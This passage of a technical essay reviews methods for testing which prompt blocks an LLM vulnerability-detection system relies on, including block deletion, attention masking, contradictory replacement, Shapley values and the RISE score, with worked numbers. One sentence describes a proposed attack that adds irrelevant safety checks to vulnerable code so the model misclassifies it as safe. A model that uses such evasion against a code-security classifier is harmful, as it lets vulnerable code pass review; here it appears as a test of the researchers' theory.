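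| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These effects are large, especially for only 20 neurons, which the researchers chose because they were more active on vulnerable code. Ablating 20 random neurons would help show whether the effects depend on which neurons are removed.

The evidence for safety detectors is much weaker. The only one in these results is the head ranked fifth, and disabling it had the opposite of the predicted effect. If the model calls code vulnerable when it finds no signs of safety, disabling a safety detector should make it call more code vulnerable. Instead, the model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had previously caught, and its answers on safe code hardly changed.

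The percentages in the table fit a test on 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the model classified correctly before the ablations, it had identified 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. Its default answer would then be "safe", and the ablations may have mostly removed its ability to answer "vulnerable". Al Atiiq and colleagues also describe a "safety default" in the ablation results, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model defaults to "vulnerable".

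The concentrated attention on safe code may partly reflect the functions' length, because a head's weights tend to be more spread out in a longer text. The average number of active units in a layer ranged from 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. A single vector in this model has only 2,304 entries, so these counts are probably totals over all tokens, and the vulnerable functions were probably much longer.

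In another experiment, the researchers inserted the average activations from safe functions while the model processed vulnerable ones. Doing this at layer 14 changed the verdict most often, in over 45% of cases, compared with fewer than 20% in the first ten layers. This is better evidence than attention by layer about when a decision forms, because it measures changes in the verdict. It suggests that the decision may form near the middle of the network, at least in this model.

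Al Atiiq and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other models or programming languages. They tested one small model on C and C++ code covering nine categories of weakness. Their claim that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity appears to come from tracing a single function. They also didn't examine retrieved knowledge or explanations, so their results don't show which block of a longer prompt would matter. They suggest an attack that would test their theory directly by adding harmless but irrelevant safety checks to vulnerable code and seeing whether the model starts to classify it as safe.

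## How can one test which block a model relies on?

A prompt with four blocks has 16 possible combinations, so researchers can test all of them on the model that gives the verdicts. Deleting or replacing text requires only a public interface, so they could test GPT-4o this way, but masking requires access to the model's internals.

A reasonable procedure for a prompt like VulTriage's would be:

1. Choose the functions, edits and measures before seeing any results. Keep the instructions, the question and the section labels the same in every version.
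2. Run the unchanged prompt several times to learn how often the verdict changes by chance.
3. Run all 16 versions on the same functions.
4. Repeat the main removals with a second kind of edit.
5. Edit random stretches of text of the same length, for comparison.
6. If the results suggest a narrower test, run it on new functions.

### Four ways to change a block

Each kind of edit changes something besides the block's content.

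| Edit | What stays the same | What the result reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the block | text of the other blocks | lost content, a shorter prompt and shifted positions |
| Mask attention to it | text, length and positions | lost content and an unusual gap |
| Replace it with unrelated text of equal length | length and positions | lost content and any effect of the new text |
| Replace it with plausible but contradictory text | length, positions, topic and format | whether the model follows the block in a conflict |

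Deleting a block shows how the system would do without it, which is the most practical question. If the sections are numbered, the analyst should keep the original numbers, as *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) does with retrieved documents, because renumbering could also change the answer.

Shortening a prompt may also make the task easier in itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted essays between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they inserted only whitespace or masked the inserted text. Deleting a long knowledge block might therefore help the model by shortening the prompt, which would make the block's content look less useful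 than it was.

Masking keeps the length and positions the same, but Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that it can itself make the right answer less likely. Liu asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for a four-digit code hidden in 32,000 tokens of other text. Visible neutral filler lowered the log-probability of the right code by 0.004 (a drop of 0.69 would halve the probability). Masking the same filler lowered it by 1.20. Statements in the same format as the right one, some of them giving a rival code, lowered it by 4.76. Liu suggests that masking hurts because it leaves long gaps in the position numbers, which don't occur in training. The gaps in a 2,000-token prompt would be much shorter. Even at 8,000 tokens, the model got 93% of the codes right with masked filler, compared with 52% at 32,000.

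A mask also has to cut every path from the block to the answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports an example from a model that takes images and text. Blocking attention from the final colon to a key word in the prompt preserved the answer in 99.7% of cases, and blocking attention to that word from the tokens in between preserved it in 90.6%. Blocking both preserved it in only 25.3%. Either test alone would have suggested that the model barely relied on the word.

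Replacing a block with unrelated text avoids both the gap and the change in length. The analyst can do this test with the filler runs proposed earlier for correcting attention shares, by recording the verdict from each run. But the new text can itself affect the verdict. For example, a catalogue entry for a weakness that clearly doesn't apply might push the model towards "No".

One can test which source a model relies on by making the sources contradict each other. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, asked models questions with retrieved passages, then changed a value in the passages, such as a date, to a false one and asked again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original value has answered from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory.

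These rates depend on the edit. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An earlier version of the test, which left the passages' titles unchanged, gave rates about twice as high. In 25.7% of records, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, output the false value with a comment that the source seemed wrong.

The earlier example has a function that copies up to 64 bytes and a terminating zero into a 64-byte buffer. An analyst could change the explanation to describe the buffer as 65 bytes long, which would make the code safe. If the verdict changes from "Yes" to "No", the model relied on the explanation over the code. This doesn't show that the original explanation influenced the verdict, since that explanation may only have repeated information in the code.

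Removing a passage and contradicting it can give different results in practice. Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages one at a time only weakly identified the answers that their test had traced to memory, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the number of answers that flip when a block is deleted. It can reveal reliance that a change in accuracy would miss. If deleting a block turns 20 right verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts right, accuracy stays the same, but 40 verdicts depended on the block. Rerunning the unchanged prompt can also flip answers, especially at a temperature of 0.7, so the analyst should compare the two counts.

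Counting flipped verdicts misses smaller changes. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict stays the same, but its log-probability drops by 0.46. Log-probability is also useful when a task is too easy or too hard for accuracy to change much. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 got 99.5% of copying problems right and no arithmetic problems. The log-probability of the right arithmetic answers could still fall even though accuracy was already zero.

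Scoring the original verdict under each edited prompt is better than generating and grading a new answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) found that when a second model grades regenerated answers, answers with similar meanings can get different scores. A yes-or-no verdict avoids most of this problem, but an explanation of the verdict would not.

A third measure compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the 2019 dispute used to compare attention weights. If $P$ is the distribution with the full prompt and $Q$ the distribution with a sentence removed, the divergence is

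$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1 bit. Their method, ARC-JSD, keeps the original response fixed, removes one sentence at a time, and adds up the divergence at every token of the response:

$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_{j} \text{JSD}\big(p(r_j \mid C),\; p(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i)\big)$$

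where $C$ is the context, $c_i$ the removed sentence and $r_j$ the $j$th token of the response. (The question and the earlier response tokens stay in the input.) The sentence with the highest score counts as the most important. They prefer this divergence to KL alone because KL can grow without limit when one distribution gives almost no probability to a token that the other favours.

Suppose removing a block changes the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, with "No" taking the rest. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.147 bits, the same as if the probability had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The divergence therefore measures how much the block affected the answer, but not whether it made "Yes" more or less likely. The change in the log-probability of "Yes" shows the direction.

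Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three sets of questions with four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. On average, it was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier methods at picking the sentence that the dataset marks as evidence, which may not be the one the model used. They also suggest reporting that the model used no evidence if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. That rule is risky when the context states the same fact twice.

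Comparing accuracy with and without a block shows whether the block helps, but each accuracy figure needs a confidence interval. In the ablation, VulTriage's full prompt got 183 of 262 functions right. A Wilson interval, which is standard for proportions, puts the underlying rate between 64% and 75%. Comparing two prompts on the same functions is more precise, because only functions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If 10% of functions fall in this group, testing 262 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. A margin of 1 point would take about 3,800 functions, and PrimeVul's paired test set has 870.

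The analyst can also get an interval by bootstrapping, which recomputes the difference on many random resamples of the data. For PrimeVul, each resample should draw whole pairs, since a function and its fixed version are nearly identical.

### Overlapping blocks

A model may have used a block even if removing that block has no effect. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports that leading models did as well or better on linguistic puzzles after researchers deleted examples that the puzzles seemed to need. The paper does not establish whether the models had memorized the puzzles, knew the languages, or worked out the answers from the remaining text. In a four-block prompt, another block may supply the same information as the one removed.

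Suppose a system's accuracy is 0.70 with all four blocks, 0.69 without the knowledge block, 0.69 without the explanation block, and 0.55 without both. If we removed only one block at a time, we would estimate that each adds 0.01 to accuracy, although the two together add 0.15.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, handle this by averaging a block's effect over every possible order of adding the blocks. Adding knowledge before the explanation raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.69, a gain of 0.14. Adding it after the explanation raises accuracy from 0.69 to 0.70, a gain of 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.075, and the explanation has the same value. The two values add up to the full accuracy gain of 0.15.

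For $n$ blocks, with $v(S)$ as the accuracy when only the blocks in $S$ are present, the value of block $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Four blocks have 24 possible orders, but the formula can be computed from just the 16 versions of the prompt. Because the number of versions doubles with each extra block, computing exact values is feasible only for a few documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

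Two papers that rank or credit retrieved sources favour Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example where removing one passage at a time fails because passages overlap, and *MaxShapley* reports better results than one-at-a-time removal on every dataset and measure. A Shapley value still combines different situations in one number, as these made-up cases show.

| How the two blocks relate | With both | Without one | Without both | Effect of removing one | Shapley value | Interaction |
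|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same information | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.075 | −0.13 |
| Separate information | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Useful only together | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.075 | +0.15 |

The interaction is the accuracy with both blocks, minus the accuracy with each one alone, plus the accuracy with neither. It is negative when the blocks can replace each other, so a developer could drop either one with little loss of accuracy. It is positive when the model needs both, so the developer could drop neither. The Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study should publish the accuracy of all 16 versions.

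*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when the model samples a new answer each time. For example, the values may no longer add up to the total effect if the full prompt gets a different score on each run. Two ways to avoid this are to score probabilities instead of sampled answers, or to store one result for each version of the prompt and reuse it.

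None of these numbers shows which of two copies the model used. When Allchin planted several copies of a record, masking any one of them no longer changed the answer, but the list of records that were each enough to produce the answer stayed accurate. An analyst can make a similar list for each function by finding the smallest sets of blocks that preserve the verdict. If the model also answers "Yes" when all four blocks are missing, a preserved "Yes" isn't evidence that it relied on the remaining blocks.

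### RISE and duplicated context

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their RISE score credits a block only for information about the output that the rest of the prompt doesn't provide:

$$\text{RISE}(B_i) = \frac{I(B_i;\, T \mid \text{other blocks})}{\sum_j I(B_j;\, T \mid \text{other blocks})}$$

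Here $T$ is the output, and $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much a block helps predict the output when the other blocks are already known.

By this definition, two exact copies of a block both score zero, as Sengupta and colleagues state. The score may help developers find text to cut, but it doesn't measure what an answer relies on, since the answer could depend entirely on the duplicated fact. Sengupta and colleagues also state that adding redundant text leaves the original blocks' scores unchanged. This conflicts with the first result, because adding a copy of an informative block would reduce that block's score to zero.

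The RISE experiments don't show a clear advantage either. In 30 tests with overlapping passages, GPT-2's attention had a "split index" of 0.84, compared with 0.01 for RISE, meaning that attention spread credit across the overlapping text. But removing one unit at a time gave the same scores as RISE on both measures in this test. In 20 examples with duplicated or reworded text, attention split credit between the copies least (0.29), followed by RISE (0.50) and removal (0.73).

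In one example, removal gave the question 92% of the credit, and RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues count this against removal, but the answer surely did depend on the question. An analyst who wants to compare sources of evidence can keep the question in every version of the prompt.

### Objections to ablation

Bastings and Filippova warn that ablation may produce text unlike anything in the training data. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show how much the choice of edit can matter. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size.

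Basu and Chakraborty found that the result can depend on whether tokens are deleted or replaced. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen tokens beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher score. In five of 28 comparisons of models and tasks, switching the edit moved the result across the 55% threshold they set for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both edits and treating agreement between them as strong evidence.

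This objection applies less to deleting whole blocks than to deleting scattered words. A vulnerability prompt is still ordinary without a retrieved catalogue entry, unlike a review with four fifths of its words missing. Deleting the source code is the exception, since it leaves a request to judge a function that isn't there. An analyst who doubts the prompts without code can keep the code in every prompt and compute Shapley values for the other three blocks from the remaining eight versions.

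Another objection is that scores depend on how much text the edit leaves. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in a popular way of grading attribution methods. The grading procedure keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores received a grade of 0.132, and none of the four methods received more than 0.089.

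Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The test was repeated for many values of $\pi$. After the correction, random scores came last on average in both models. But on the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words, last-layer attention did about as well as random scores (0.768 against 0.779 in one model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the other).

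Block length also affects removal tests, since deleting 1,000 tokens of knowledge removes ten times as much text as deleting a 100-token explanation. This doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to keep a whole block. But to claim that knowledge matters more *because of what it contains*, an analyst should also replace random 100-token stretches of the knowledge block and compare those effects with the effect of replacing the explanation.

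Huang and Chan also rerun the model in two ways. Their main test lets the model recompute its attention after the edit, while a second version keeps the attention weights frozen from the original prompt. The main test is the right test of reliance, because freezing the weights has the same drawback here as in DePass. The difference between the two results roughly shows how much of a block's effect comes from redirecting attention.

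Ablating parts of the model is easier to get wrong than editing text. Huang found existing code that was meant to switch off one attention head in GPT-2. It instead zeroed part of the attention sublayer's output, where the heads are already mixed together, so it removed a bit of many heads. Huang compared it with a corrected version that acts before the mixing. Across 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

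With the corrected version, Huang chose five heads using half of the copying problems and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the effect of the chosen five. The matched controls therefore support the claim that these heads matter for copying, but not that they are specific to it, since the difference between copying and arithmetic wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078) and was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

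Researchers who mask blocks can check their code in a similar way, by changing the words inside a masked block while keeping the number of tokens the same. If no position outside the block can attend to it in any layer, the verdict's probability should stay the same apart from rounding. Any larger change means the mask isn't fully blocking attention to the block.

### Where attention shares fit

Attention can help an analyst choose which sentences of a long block to test. In the knowledge block, the analyst could remove the five sentences ranked highest by attention or by AT2's learned scores. Removing five others at random would show how much this shortlist misses.

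Attention can also supplement the tests when there are too many prompts to rerun. In 126,473 trials with five models, Liu compared the loss in log-probability with the attention that eight selected heads gave to the statement containing the code. The logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2% to 8%. But in prompts without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu didn't test the effect of changing attention, so this is evidence that attention predicts failure but not that it causes it. A team with thousands of verdicts could run removals on a sample, check whether attention predicts their effects in that model, and rely on attention for the rest only if it does.

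If a study measures attention shares on the same model and prompts as its deletion and replacement tests, it could list each block's length, its attention share, and the effects of deleting and replacing it, with intervals for both effects. Differences between a block's share and its effects then suggest what to test next. If the knowledge block has a large share but deleting it changes little, the analyst can delete it together with the explanation to see whether the two overlap. If the control information has a small share but a large effect, masking it from only the final position would show whether the information had already reached other positions that the model uses.
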